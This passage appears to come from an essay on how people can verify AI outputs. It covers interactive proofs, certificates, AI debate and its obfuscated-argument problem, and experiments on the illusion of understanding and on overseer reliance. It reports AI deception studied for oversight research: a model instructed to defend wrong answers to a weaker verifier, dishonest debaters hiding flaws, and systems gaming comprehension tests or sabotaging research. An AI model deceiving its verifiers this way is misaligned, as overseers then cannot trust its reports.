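4. Peggy opens those two envelopes. Victor rejects the claim unless they contain two different colours from the agreed three.
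5. Peggy throws the envelopes away, and they start again with a new shuffle.

If the map cannot be coloured with three colours, at least one pair of neighbours must be wrong whatever Peggy seals in the envelopes. On a map with 100 borders, Victor has at least a 1/100 chance of finding a wrong pair in each round. Peggy's chance of passing all of the first 1,400 rounds is below one in a million.

Victor only ever sees pairs of different colours. The shuffling makes every such pair equally likely, so he could have written an identical-looking record without Peggy. Computer scientists call a proof zero knowledge when someone without access to the prover could simulate everything the verifier sees. For the same reason, Victor can't convince anyone else by showing them the record. He is convinced only because he chose the borders himself, after Peggy had sealed the envelopes.

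On a computer, encryption takes the place of the envelopes. The protocol is the extreme case of checking a claim without understanding it, though people use such protocols to protect secrets, and an overseer would usually be glad to learn more.

### Certificates for single answers

A *certifying algorithm* returns a certificate with each answer. For example, a program might return 18 as the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198, with the numbers 4 and −5 as the certificate. The user checks that 18 divides both 252 and 198, and that 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18. Any common divisor of 252 and 198 also divides the left side of this equation, so it divides 18 and can't be larger.

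The user has to trust this short check but not the program that found the numbers, which may be long, secret or full of bugs. *Proof-of-work certificates that can be efficiently computed in the cloud* (2018) mentions a larger example of this, in which a computer algebra system does a complex calculation and a proof assistant then checks the certificate.

*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) begins with a student who gets an answer from a model that scores 90% on algebra tests. The score is an average, so the student can't tell from it whether this particular answer is right. The paper defines a *self-proving model* as one that usually gives a correct answer and also convinces a fixed verifier that the answer is correct. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues trained small language models to do this.

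An experiment tested the idea on greatest common divisors of numbers up to 10,000. A model trained only to give answers was right 99.8% of the time. A model trained on examples that included certificates was right 98.8% of the time but gave a valid certificate for only 60.3% of the problems. Further training that rewarded accepted certificates raised this to 78.3%. Including intermediate steps of the calculation in the training examples worked best, producing correct answers 98.6% of the time and valid certificates 96.0% of the time.

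The first model was right most often, but its users can't tell which answers are wrong. Users of the last model can identify 96.0% of its answers as correct, but have to set aside the other 4.0%, more than half of which are also correct.

Soundness is a property of the verifier, and it holds for every question and every model, even a malicious one. The 96.0%, by contrast, is one model's average over one set of questions, and it could be much lower on other questions. A certificate therefore shows that a single output is correct, but not that the system is reliable. Even after accepting a thousand correct, certified divisors from a model, an overseer has little reason to trust its answer to a question that no verifier covers.

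### When the verifier is a person

These results assume the verifier carries out every check correctly, but people make mistakes. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) works out what can still be guaranteed when the prover is a large language model (LLM) and the verifier is a person with limited time, attention and expertise.

In the main example, an LLM draws up a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement that must hold for the claim to be true, draws one at random, asks the LLM for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. Suppose Lee is giving a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and joining a panel at 10:15. If the organiser draws the requirement that these sessions don't overlap, the check exposes the conflict whatever the LLM replies. The organiser can also ask for clarification,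 which may suggest what to look at next. But the probability that a clarification will expose a false claim is unknown, so it doesn't count as evidence.

The organiser sets two error targets: the largest acceptable chance of accepting a false claim, and the largest acceptable chance of failing to accept a true one. Whether a review meets them depends on three numbers for each check:

- q, the highest chance that a false claim passes when the person does the check correctly (1/2 for Freivalds' test)
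- c, the lowest chance that the person does the check correctly
- a, the lowest chance that an honest LLM gives an adequate reply

A false claim can pass because the check misses the error or because the person slips. Its chance of passing is at most 1 − c(1 − q). If every check has the same numbers, a false claim passes all n checks with probability at most

(1 − c(1 − q))ⁿ,

and a true claim passes them all with probability at least

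(ac)ⁿ.

Both numbers shrink as n grows. More checks make it harder for a false claim to pass, but they also give a true claim more chances to fail through a poor reply or a careless mistake. The first target therefore sets a minimum number of checks, and the second sets a maximum. Sometimes the minimum is above the maximum, and then these bounds can't guarantee both targets with any number of checks.

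The guarantee against false claims also has to hold when the LLM adapts its replies to earlier questions and the person stops as soon as the evidence seems sufficient. Zhang and colleagues handle this with a running score that starts at 1. Each passed check multiplies the score by 1/(1 − c(1 − q)), and a failed check ends the review. With a 5% target for false acceptance, the person accepts the claim when the score reaches 20. If the claim is false, the score can't rise on average, so it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, just as a gambler who starts with £1 and plays only fair games has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever holding £20.

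### Several small checks or one large one

Zhang and colleagues then compare two ways for a person with some expertise and an arithmetic tool to check a product of two 20 by 20 matrices. The person can multiply the matrices out once, or split the same total effort across five runs of Freivalds' check. The targets are to accept a false product at most 5% of the time and a true one at least 90% of the time.

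| Review | Accepts a false product | Accepts a true product |
|---|---|---|
| One full multiplication | At most 6.2% | At least 93.8% |
| Five of Freivalds' checks | At most 3.3% | At least 91.1% |

Multiplying everything out would be a perfect check if the person never made a mistake, but the example assumes a mistake 6.2% of the time, and any mistake might let a false product through. Each small check misses half of all false products even when done without mistakes, but a false product is accepted only if it passes all five. Four checks would be too few to meet the first target, and six would be too many to meet the second.

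This result depends on assumptions about how hard each task is for a person. If multiplying out is only half as demanding as the example assumes, it meets both targets too. The theorem shows that several small checks are better when each is easier by enough to make up for the reduced effort per check and the extra chances for a true claim to fail. Nobody has measured whether real reviewers meet this condition. The value of c also has to allow for an LLM that presents accurate replies in a way that makes mistakes more likely.

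Small checks work well for matrices because multiplying by a random column involves every entry of C, so even one wrong entry can change the result. But if a schedule has 100 requirements and violates one, a random draw finds the violation only 1% of the time. Zhang and colleagues calculate that an organiser who does 90% of checks correctly would need 332 passed checks to reduce the chance of missing the violation to 5%. Going through all 100 requirements once would be much quicker.

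The simulations in *Trust but Verify* (2026) used a second LLM as the verifier and had no human participants. The verifier chose its own questions instead of following the prescribed checks, so the theorems don't apply to the results. On 198 difficult science questions, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 answered and the smaller Haiku 4.5 reviewed. The answers that Haiku accepted unchanged were right 93.5% of the time, compared with 51.1% for the rest. On 513 harder questions from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted 32.1% of wrong initial answers unchanged but only 25.0% of right ones. The paper attributes this failure to the verifier lacking the knowledge to judge the answers.

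Zhang and colleagues also told Sonnet to defend wrong answers to the science questions. Haiku accepted 6.1% of these answers, or 9.1% when they also told Sonnet that it was facing a smaller model and should keep its defence convincing. These rates cover only two ways of deceiving a verifier, whereas a soundness guarantee would have to cover every possible way.

### Questions without a specification

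Even a perfect certificate shows only that a result meets its specification, whether the result is a nursing schedule or a formally verified program. Zhang and colleagues point out that somebody has to justify separately that the formal claim matches the original one. A further certificate can't fully replace this judgement, because it would need its own specification.

Most questions that people put to AI systems have no specification. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives the example of a long legal contract written by an AI system. Whether each passage is acceptable is a matter of human judgement, and having a lawyer read every draft would cost too much. Shamir's theorem doesn't help, because it requires a complete mathematical description of the computation, and nobody can write a lawyer's judgement as a formula. Theorists instead treat the lawyer as an *oracle*, a black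 box that answers questions without showing how, and look for protocols that need to consult it only a few times.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes having two AI systems debate a question before a human judge. Each system gives an answer, then they take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which of them said the most useful true things. One wins when the other loses. In the paper's example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge has to settle only the last disputed point. The full reason for the right answer is a tree of possible arguments and counterarguments, but the judge sees a single path through it. If both debaters are strong, that path is evidence about the whole tree,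 so the judge can reach the right answer without knowing most of the reasons for it.

Counting prime numbers shows why this can work. There are 25 primes up to 100, but suppose Alice claims 26. Bob asks for separate counts for 1 to 50 and 51 to 100. The true counts are 15 and 10, so Alice has to lie about at least one of them to reach 26. Bob picks a half where she lied and asks her to divide it again. After a few more rounds, Alice is defending a false claim about a single number, such as that 87 is prime, and the judge can check that 87 = 3 × 29. For a count up to a trillion, about forty rounds are enough.

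Irving and colleagues prove that a judge with modest computing power can settle any question in PSPACE by judging a debate between two AI systems, provided both play perfectly. A judge who examines one system's argument without an opponent can settle only questions whose answers have short written certificates. Interactive proofs with a single prover also cover PSPACE, but the debate result still holds when the computation consults an oracle, so it can apply to questions that depend on human judgement.

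The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues call the comparison with real AI systems only an analogy. In practice, debate depends on their central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they leave to experiments with judges to test.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported a serious problem with that claim. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that it is prime because it has no factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these statements is false, but can't say which without knowing roughly where a factor lies. If the honest debater guesses, the dishonest one can divide the range it picked in two and repeat the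 argument. Almost every small range the judge looks at will contain no factor, so the argument will seem to hold up.

Barnes and Christiano call this an *obfuscated argument*. Both debaters know that it contains a flaw, but neither can find it. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular example would fool a judge, who could learn that factors are hard to find and so expect the honest debater to fail. But when they had people debate physics problems, such as one about icebergs, dishonest debaters could build arguments of this kind that the judge couldn't tell from honest ones. The dishonest debater keeps adding claims that sound relevant and have about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. After enough of these, several are probably false, and the debater can use them to support the wrong answer without knowing which ones they are.

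A judge who distrusted every long argument in which each step has to be right would also reject many honest arguments. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough for someone to find a single flaw, or robust enough that it would take many flaws to overturn it. They think many important decisions can't be justified in either way. An expert may have good reason to be 90% sure of something because of concepts and experience that a layperson lacks. Experts can much less often write out an argument for such a belief that a layperson can check step by step.

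### Replies to the problem

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) showed that an honest debater with realistic computing power can win even against a dishonest one with exponentially more, but the debaters have to write out the complete argument in steps that a person could judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this can be impossible in practice because the argument may be far too long to write out for people, even when the AI system's own version is short.

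*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a later protocol, *prover-estimator debate*, that avoids writing everything out. Alice divides her argument into smaller claims, and Bob only has to say how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a claim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. She scores points if she is right, and more points the further off he was.

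Suppose Alice makes ten claims, one of them false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only a tenth. If she hides a flaw the same way in the next round, his estimate will be off by about a hundredth. Bob therefore doesn't have to find the flaw, and Alice gains little from an argument whose flaw she can't find herself. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob, with computing power comparable to Alice's, can counter any dishonest strategy if she makes only a few claims at a time.

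But Bob can also defeat some correct arguments by giving low estimates to many of their claims. To be sure of winning, an honest Alice needs a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion does not depend on small changes in how likely its parts are. If two thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works, serious errors in a few of them would not change the majority. A long proof in which every step has to be right is much less stable, and for such arguments the protocol takes almost as much work as checking everything. Stability is also easy to define incorrectly. A mistake in the definition made the main theorem wrong in an earlier version of the paper, and three researchers who have since joined as authors found and corrected the error.

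Chen and colleagues use a single prover instead of two debaters, because two AI systems may not be equally capable and both may be dishonest. Other researchers had already proved that no single-prover protocol can work efficiently for every question that relies on an oracle. If the final answer depends on each of a million human judgements, for example, the verifier has to check them all. Chen and colleagues therefore require the answer to be *robust*, meaning that changing a small share of the judgements, say 1%, would not change it. To get a wrong answer accepted, the prover has to misreport more than 1% of the judgements, and a random sample of a few hundred will probably include one of those. The prover also has to send a short summary of all its reported judgements at the start, so that it cannot adjust them once it knows what the verifier will ask.

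They argue that robustness is a natural requirement, because people make mistakes and an important conclusion shouldn't depend on one person's opinion on one point. But the requirement excludes a lot, as their own example shows. If a contract is acceptable only when every clause is, one bad clause out of a thousand makes the contract unacceptable, and a small sample would probably miss that clause.

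Both the prover-estimator debate and these single-prover protocols treat human judgements as defining what is correct. Chen's protocol guarantees that the verifier reaches the conclusion people would have reached by judging every step themselves. If every competent lawyer would overlook the danger in a clause, the protocol would report that the clause is acceptable, and by its standard that report would be correct. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, assume that the truth is independent of the reviewer, who may be wrong about it.

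Such a guarantee supports trust in a whole AI system only with a further argument. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The argument depends on four claims: that the agent has become good at debate, that being good at debate makes it mostly honest, that it will not become much less honest once it is in use, and that its work can tolerate some errors. Theorems about debate mainly support the second claim, and only if real judges and debaters meet the theorems' assumptions.

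## Experiments on understanding and the feeling of understanding

Debate can work only if its judges can tell good arguments from bad ones. Judges rely partly on whether an argument seems to make sense, and psychologists have compared that feeling with what people can actually do. Their experiments used zippers, word puzzles and university mathematics rather than AI systems. But an overseer who reads an AI system's rationale relies on the same feeling, so it helps to know how that feeling fails in simpler cases.

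### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published experiments in which people rated their understanding of everyday things lower after trying to explain them in writing. Psychologists call this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the procedure. Participants learned a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener, and wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of them. Then they answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again.

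People overestimated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta, so the illusion isn't just general overconfidence. *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing* (Silk-Eglit and Kurtz, 2011) reports that the illusion disappeared for procedures, but questions how Rozenblit and Keil interpreted the contrast.

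One possible cause is that people answer an easier question than the one they were asked. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone connecting a phone to a Bluetooth speaker who asks "How does this work?" and wants instructions, not an account of short-range radio. Similarly, someone who can use a zipper may feel they know how it works. People may also count knowledge they could easily look up as their own. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (2026) predicts that search engines and AI systems will make this worse, especially when people mistake a shallow answer for a deep one.

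The usual account of the experiment is that writing an explanation reveals specific gaps. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) tested this by asking people to rate six items, explain one, and then rate all six again. In the second and third experiments, a comparison group copied out a description of a bedroom instead of explaining an item. The table shows how far the average rating fell on the seven-point scale.

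| Experiment | Item they explained | Items they didn't explain | After copying text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (240 people) | 0.39 | 0.54 | No such group |
| 2 (327 people) | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| 3 (264 people) | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.15 |

After trying to explain how a helicopter works, people also gave lower ratings of how well they understood zippers. The effect still carried over between items in the third experiment, which mixed machines with snow, earthquakes and economic policy. Copying text also lowered the ratings, so part of the drop comes from being asked twice. In the second experiment, the difference between explaining an item and copying text was barely significant, even on a one-sided test.

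Trying to explain something therefore seems to make people more modest in general, rather than help them find a particular gap in their understanding. Both ratings are also self-reports, and a lower one isn't necessarily more accurate. An overseer who has to write out an AI system's reasoning before approving it may become less overconfident, but the drop in confidence won't show which step they misunderstood. Someone who checks the written explanation might find that step.

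### Explanations with irrelevant neuroscience

People also misjudge explanations that others give them. In 2008 Weisberg, Keil and colleagues gave people short descriptions of psychological phenomena, each followed by an explanation. One phenomenon was the attentional blink, in which people watching a rapid stream of images tend to miss a second target that comes soon after the first. Good explanations gave a mechanism, while bad ones restated the finding. Half of each kind also included a remark about the brain that added nothing to the logic.

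The first study had 81 participants without training in neuroscience, according to *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (2024), which replicated the effect in a classroom and online. *Neuroscientific evidence in the courtroom* reports that the irrelevant neuroscience made the bad explanations more satisfying but had no effect on the good ones. Students taking an introductory course in cognitive neuroscience showed the same pattern, so a little training did not prevent the effect.

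A follow-up by Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins ruled out explanation length and jargon as causes. In that study, adding neuroscience raised non-experts' ratings overall, and especially for bad explanations. *Idea Technology and Ideology* adds that experts, by contrast, thought the neuroscience made the good explanations worse.

Other features besides neuroscience have this effect. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* lists studies in which people preferred longer explanations, explanations with more causes, and explanations that gave the phenomenon a label with no further content. An AI system can add all of these features to a wrong answer as easily as to a right one.

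### When the "aha" feeling is misleading

Readers are more likely to trust an explanation if it comes with a sudden sense that everything fits. In 2020 Ruben Laukkonen and colleagues tested whether that feeling would also make people more likely to believe unrelated claims. They showed people statements with one word scrambled, such as "ithlium is the lightest of all metals". Unscrambling "lithium" gives no evidence about the metal's weight. Yet people rated both true and false statements as truer when they had solved the scrambled word, especially if the solution came with an "aha" moment.

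A follow-up, *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true* (2022), found a similar effect on statements about how the world works. It suggests the QAnon conspiracy theory as a real-life example, since followers had to piece together vague clues themselves. This is speculative but would fit the laboratory results.

People can also have this feeling about a wrong solution. *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming* (2022) describes two experiments in which people first saw words on a theme and then solved anagrams that resembled other words on that theme. For example, someone who has just seen words about hospitals might look at TAPTENS and suddenly see PATIENT, although the letters spell PATENTS. Participants often had "aha" moments about wrong words. These false insights felt weaker than true ones, so the strength of the feeling was some evidence of whether a solution was correct.

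A feeling of insight is often a good sign that a solution is correct. *Normative Data for 84 UK English Rebus Puzzles* summarises a 2016 study by Carola Salvi and colleagues, which used four kinds of puzzle and found that solutions that came with insight were more often correct than those worked out step by step. Other researchers found the same when people tried to work out how magic tricks were done. *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Multiply-Constrained Problem Solving* gives figures from more than 400 people who did three kinds of word puzzle. In one kind, the solver has to find a word that combines with three others, such as "sun" for "light", "day" and "set".

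| Puzzle | Correct when the answer came by insight | Correct when worked out step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Compound remote associates (as above) | 63% | 38% |
| TriBond | 38% | 19% |
| LocBond | 63% | 34% |

Insight roughly doubled accuracy in two of the three puzzles. But more than a third of the insights were wrong even in the easier puzzles, and most were wrong in TriBond.

Salvi and colleagues' explanation also limits what the result implies for readers. They propose that insights arrive complete or not at all, whereas someone working step by step can run out of time and guess. If so, part of insight's advantage comes from bad guesses among the step-by-step solutions. A person reading an AI system's argument isn't guessing against the clock, and didn't produce the solution. Readers do have moments of insight, and 61% of the people learning a new mathematical concept in *Now I Get It!*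 (2024) reported at least one. But that figure doesn't show how often those people had understood the concept correctly.

Laukkonen and colleagues describe the feeling as a *Eureka heuristic*, a quick way of deciding which ideas to trust. *Tulving's (1989) Doctrine of Concordance Revisited* (2025) explains that this account treats the feeling as separate from the process that solves the problem. The two usually occur together, but an experimenter can trigger one without the other. In *Insight Is Not in the Problem*, Webb, Little and Cropper (2016) cite Janet Metcalfe's earlier finding that people often felt very close to a solution just before giving a plausible wrong answer.

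### Proofs that students liked and then forgot

The experiments so far used short texts and puzzles. The mathematician Lara Alcock tried something closer to a real explanation. She made eight *e-Proofs* for a university course in analysis, each showing a proof on screen with recorded commentary on its parts. Boxes and arrows marked the lines she was discussing, and the rest turned grey. Students could replay the commentary as often as they liked.

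*Multimedia resources designed to support learning from written proofs* (Roy, Inglis and Alcock, 2017) reports a survey in which 38 students rated the e-Proofs highly, giving them an average of 25.5 out of 32. The respondents were only about a third of the class, and students may welcome anything extra a lecturer provides, so the team ran an experiment.

In one experiment, 49 students spent 15 minutes on an unfamiliar theorem, with 21 randomly assigned to use an e-Proof and 28 to read the same proof on paper. Both groups then took an 18-point comprehension test. One question asked where the proof shows that a function meets the conditions of an earlier theorem, and another asked for an interval on which two given functions satisfy the premises of the new theorem. The groups did about equally well. When they retook the test two weeks later, the e-Proof group's score had dropped by 2.8 points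 and the paper group's by 1.3.

The study tested only 49 students on one proof. The groups' averages across both tests were almost identical, so the e-Proof group must have started slightly ahead and finished slightly behind. This is better evidence that e-Proof readers forgot faster than that they ended up knowing much less. Still, the e-Proof had no lasting benefit despite its popularity, and a single test on the day would have missed the difference in forgetting.

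A second study looked for the cause by tracking the eyes of 34 students as they read four proofs, two in each format. Readers' eyes stop briefly at one place after another, and longer stops are a sign of harder mental work. The average stop lasted 301 milliseconds for ordinary proofs and 300 for e-Proofs with the commentary playing, but 287 for e-Proofs with it off. Roy and colleagues suggest that students who could rely on the commentary did less work of their own when reading. Alternatively, students may have found a line easier to reread because they had just heard it explained. The results don't show which explanation is right, and the study found no difference in comprehension immediately afterwards.

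Roy and colleagues conclude that lecturers should first teach students to explain proofs to themselves. In earlier experiments by Hodds and colleagues, a short booklet on how to do this improved students' comprehension of proofs they read later. A similar exercise might help an overseer, though it would take more effort than listening to a good explanation.

### How mathematicians rank explanations

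Experts may be better than novices at recognizing a good explanation. In *Mathematicians’ assessments of the explanatory value of proofs*, Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues asked 38 research mathematicians in Auckland and at Rutgers University to compare nine proofs that if x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6 = 2x − 2, then x is 1 or 4. The mathematicians saw two proofs at a time and chose the one that better explained why the statement holds. Each made twenty choices, for a total of 760.

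The participants agreed closely. When the researchers repeatedly split them into two random halves and scored the proofs separately from each half's choices, the two sets of scores had an average correlation of 0.947, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The Auckland and Rutgers scores also matched closely. These findings are hard to reconcile with Lange's view that it makes no sense to ask for an explanation of a result with no striking feature, because this equation has no obvious striking feature and mathematicians still had no trouble ranking explanations of it.

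Less reassuringly, two of the nine proofs contained the same argument but scored very differently. A short narrative version came first, with a score of 1.52, while a more detailed version set out in two columns scored −0.18. In the statistical model behind the scores, that gap means a mathematician would prefer the narrative version about 85% of the time. The researchers had told participants to consider only how well each proof explained the result and to ignore how an audience might receive it. Mejía Ramos and colleagues suspect that the extra detail got in the way of readers who didn't need it.

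The scores also contradicted some common beliefs. Philosophers often use pictures as examples of explanatory proofs, but the visual proof came second to last. A proof by contradiction, a kind that many authors consider unexplanatory, came fourth. However, there was only one proof of each kind, and the theorem is much simpler than anything an overseer would need help with.

High agreement among experts shows that they are responding to something in the text, but nobody tested whether they learned more from the proofs they ranked highly. An AI company that used such rankings to choose between explanations would be measuring a shared taste that depends partly on layout.

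### Nguyen on clarity

In *The seductions of clarity*, the philosopher Nguyen tries to explain why the feeling of understanding is so easy to exploit. Nobody can investigate everything thoroughly, so people need a quick way to decide when they have thought enough. Nguyen proposes that they use the feeling of clarity, so they keep thinking while they are confused and stop when the matter seems clear. Someone who can produce that feeling artificially can therefore get people to stop inquiring before they find the flaws.

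Nguyen asks what real understanding feels like in order to work out how someone could fake it. Scattered facts seem to fall into place, and afterwards the person feels at ease sorting new cases, making connections and explaining things to others. A manipulator would design a system of ideas to produce both feelings. This is easier than it sounds, because the system only has to seem clear long enough for people to stop inquiring. A manipulator can also give up accuracy wherever it makes the story less satisfying, which an honest explainer can't do.

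Nguyen's first example is conspiracy theories. A conspiracy theory sorts people into two sides and explains almost any event, including criticism of the theory, which followers are told to expect. In his second example, nobody intends to deceive. A university where he worked converted students' test scores into "learning outcomes", which then counted as evidence that the department, and finally the whole university, was achieving its core values. Using the system felt productive because every statement fitted into the next. Nguyen thinks such measures can discourage people from asking whether what is measured is worth having.

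He doesn't think it foolish to rely on clarity, and cites Rolf Reber and Christian Unkelbach's analysis of a related habit, believing claims that are easy to process. This habit works well when most of the claims people meet are true. Suppose that 80% of true claims and 40% of false ones come with a clear explanation. If nine claims in ten are true, a clearly explained claim has about a 95% chance of being true. If only half are true, the chance falls to about 67%. And if someone makes the false claims as clear as the true ones, clarity is no evidence that a claim is true.

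The experiments show that people can feel they understand something without understanding it, and that others can induce this feeling with a scrambled word or an irrelevant remark about the brain. They provide much less evidence that clarity makes people stop inquiring. The studies of neuroscience and insight recorded ratings, not whether participants would have asked further questions. The eye-tracking study comes closest, since students with a commentary available seemed to work less on the text, but it measured effort over fractions of a second. Nguyen presents the idea that clarity ends inquiry as a plausible hypothesis that needs more testing.

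His remedy is to become suspicious of ideas that are too easy to accept, as many people have learned to be suspicious of food engineered to be irresistible. But the norm proof about sums of two squares is also pleasing and easy to extend, and it is correct. A reader who distrusted everything that felt like that would lose many of the best explanations, so it seems better to test what the reader can do.

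### Questions that test understanding

If understanding is a set of abilities, as Avigad holds, a test can sample them. Roy and colleagues wrote the questions for their eye-tracking study using a model of proof comprehension that Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos and colleagues published in 2012. The table applies the model's seven parts to the two proofs that the product of two sums of two squares is a sum of two squares.

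| What the question tests | The expansion | The norm proof |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of terms and statements | Is 7 a sum of two squares? | What is the norm of 3 + 2i? |
| Logical status | Does the proof assume the final formula or derive it? | Does the proof assume that norms multiply or derive it? |
| Justification of a step | Why does bringing in 2abcd leave the total unchanged? | Where does the proof use the fact that conjugation preserves multiplication? |
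| Main idea | Summarise the proof in a sentence | Summarise the proof in a sentence |
| Structure | Which terms go into each square? | Which two facts together give the theorem? |
| Transfer | Does the theorem also hold for numbers of the form a² + 3b²? | The same question |
| Examples | Use the proof to write 10 × 5 as a sum of two squares | The same question |

Both proofs prepare a reader about equally well for most of these questions. For instance, either one gives 50 = 5² + 5². The questions about the main idea and transfer better distinguish the two proofs.

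**Restating the main idea.** A good summary of the norm proof is that sums of two squares are norms, and norms multiply. The expansion has no comparable idea beyond "multiply out and regroup". Summaries are hard to mark with a fixed key, so Davies (2020), in *Comparative Judgment and Proof*, had judges compare them in pairs. Davies found strong evidence that the resulting scores were reliable and valid. Readers could keep the proof in front of them, so the test relied less on memory. But a reader can repeat "norms multiply" without knowing what a norm is, especially if the explanation ends with a neat summary.

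One way to test whether a reader understands a proof is to ask where it uses a particular assumption. The norm proof uses the fact that conjugation preserves multiplication at one point, where the conjugate of αβ becomes α′β′. Finding that step can show that a reader knows what the argument depends on, but a reader with the text available might find it by looking for a matching phrase. It is harder to fake an answer about which later steps would fail without the assumption.

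**Applying the method to a new case.** The norm proof adapts to a² + 3b² just as it did to a² + 2b², now using √−3. For example, 4 = 1² + 3 × 1² and 7 = 2² + 3 × 1². Multiplying (1 + √−3)(2 + √−3) gives −1 + 3√−3, so 4 × 7 = 28 = 1² + 3 × 3². A reader of the expansion has to discover that 6abcd now replaces 2abcd. Someone good at algebra will manage this, so a correct answer doesn't show that the explanation was responsible. Finding that out would also require testing similar people who hadn't read it.

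**Predicting what changes if a premise changes.** Suppose the theorem were about sums of *three* squares. A reader who understands the norm proof should see that it no longer applies, because it relies on numbers with two parts. The new claim might still have another proof, but a counterexample rules that out. Both 3 = 1² + 1² + 1² and 5 = 2² + 1² + 0² are sums of three squares, but their product, 15, is not. The theorem is true again for four squares, though the norm proof gives no reason to expect this. A test like this can therefore penalise readers for not knowing something the explanation never told them. Researchers who study explanations of AI models use a related test, asking people to predict what a model will do.

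**Finding a planted error.** An obvious error to plant is a wrong sign in the expansion, which a reader can catch by trying a few numbers. A subtler one leaves the norm proof unchanged but replaces the theorem with its converse: if a product is a sum of two squares, then so are both factors. The converse is false, because 9 = 3² + 0² and 9 = 3 × 3, but 3 is not a sum of two squares. Roy and colleagues cite studies in which some undergraduates accepted a proof of the converse as a proof of the theorem, and in one, students admitted they hadn't read the theorem first. Mathematicians usually notice the mismatch. However, a reader who knows there is an error will read more suspiciously than usual, and one who finds it may still miss an error that nobody planted.

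An explainer who knows the test can also prepare the reader for it. If an AI system learns that readers will have to deal with a² + 3b², it can add a sentence telling them to use √−3. They will pass, but may be no better at anything else. One defence is to choose the questions after the system has submitted its explanation, as the overseer in Freivalds' test tosses the coins only after receiving the matrix. But there are far fewer sensible questions about a proof than ways for a thousand coins to land, so a capable system could guess many of them. Also, no theorem limits how often a reader who understands nothing will pass. Testing readers again after a couple of weeks would at least show whether they remembered what they were told.

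Someone also has to know the right answers. That is easy with sums of two squares, but if an AI system produces an argument that nobody else could have found, the only answer key may come from the same system. This problem affects transfer questions least, because anyone can check that 28 = 1² + 3 × 3² without understanding where it came from.

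## Experiments on overseers who judge AI answers with and without explanations

Researchers can get around the missing answer key by using questions they already know the answers to. In a typical experiment, participants see a question and an AI system's answer, and decide whether to accept it. Some also see an explanation. The researchers can then measure whether the explanation helped people notice wrong answers.

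### How to measure an overseer

Suppose an AI system answers 100 questions and gets 60 of them right. An overseer accepts 48 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones. The overseer's acceptance rate for right answers is 48 out of 60, or 80%. The *false acceptance rate*, the share of wrong answers that the overseer accepts, is 20 out of 40, or 50%. The overseer has judged 68 answers correctly, by accepting 48 right ones and rejecting 20 wrong ones.

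If an explanation raises the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers by the same amount, the overseer has become more willing to accept answers but no better at telling right from wrong. This can still look like an improvement, because an overseer who accepts more answers will be correct more often when most of the system's answers are right.

A third measure therefore compares the person with AI help to the person alone and the AI system alone. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) call it *complementary performance* when the two together do better than either alone. They reviewed earlier studies that had credited explanations with improving people's decisions, and found that the system would usually have done better by itself. In one study, people predicting strangers' incomes were right 65% of the time alone and 73% of the time with explained predictions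 from an AI system, but the system alone was right 75% of the time. Perhaps people improved only because the explanations led them to follow a system that was more accurate than they were.

### Early studies and the cost of checking

To rule this out, Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which the AI system was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). The explanations were highlights of the words that had most influenced the system for the reviews, and written rationales for the logic questions.

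On every task, people with AI help did better than either people or the system alone. They did just as well without explanations, when they saw only the system's answer and how confident it was. Explanations made people more accurate when the system was right but less accurate when it was wrong, so overall accuracy changed little.

A pilot study with the beer reviews suggested why. Some reviews open with praise and end in disappointment, and a reader who sees the praise highlighted can easily stop there. When the researchers also highlighted words that pointed the other way, people followed wrong answers less often, but their overall accuracy was slightly lower than with one-sided highlighting.

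Other researchers had tried making people think harder, for instance by making them wait before they could see the explanation. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, report that this made people accept fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones. They suspected that people were making a reasonable choice about effort, since there is little reason to check an explanation if checking it takes as much work as answering the question.

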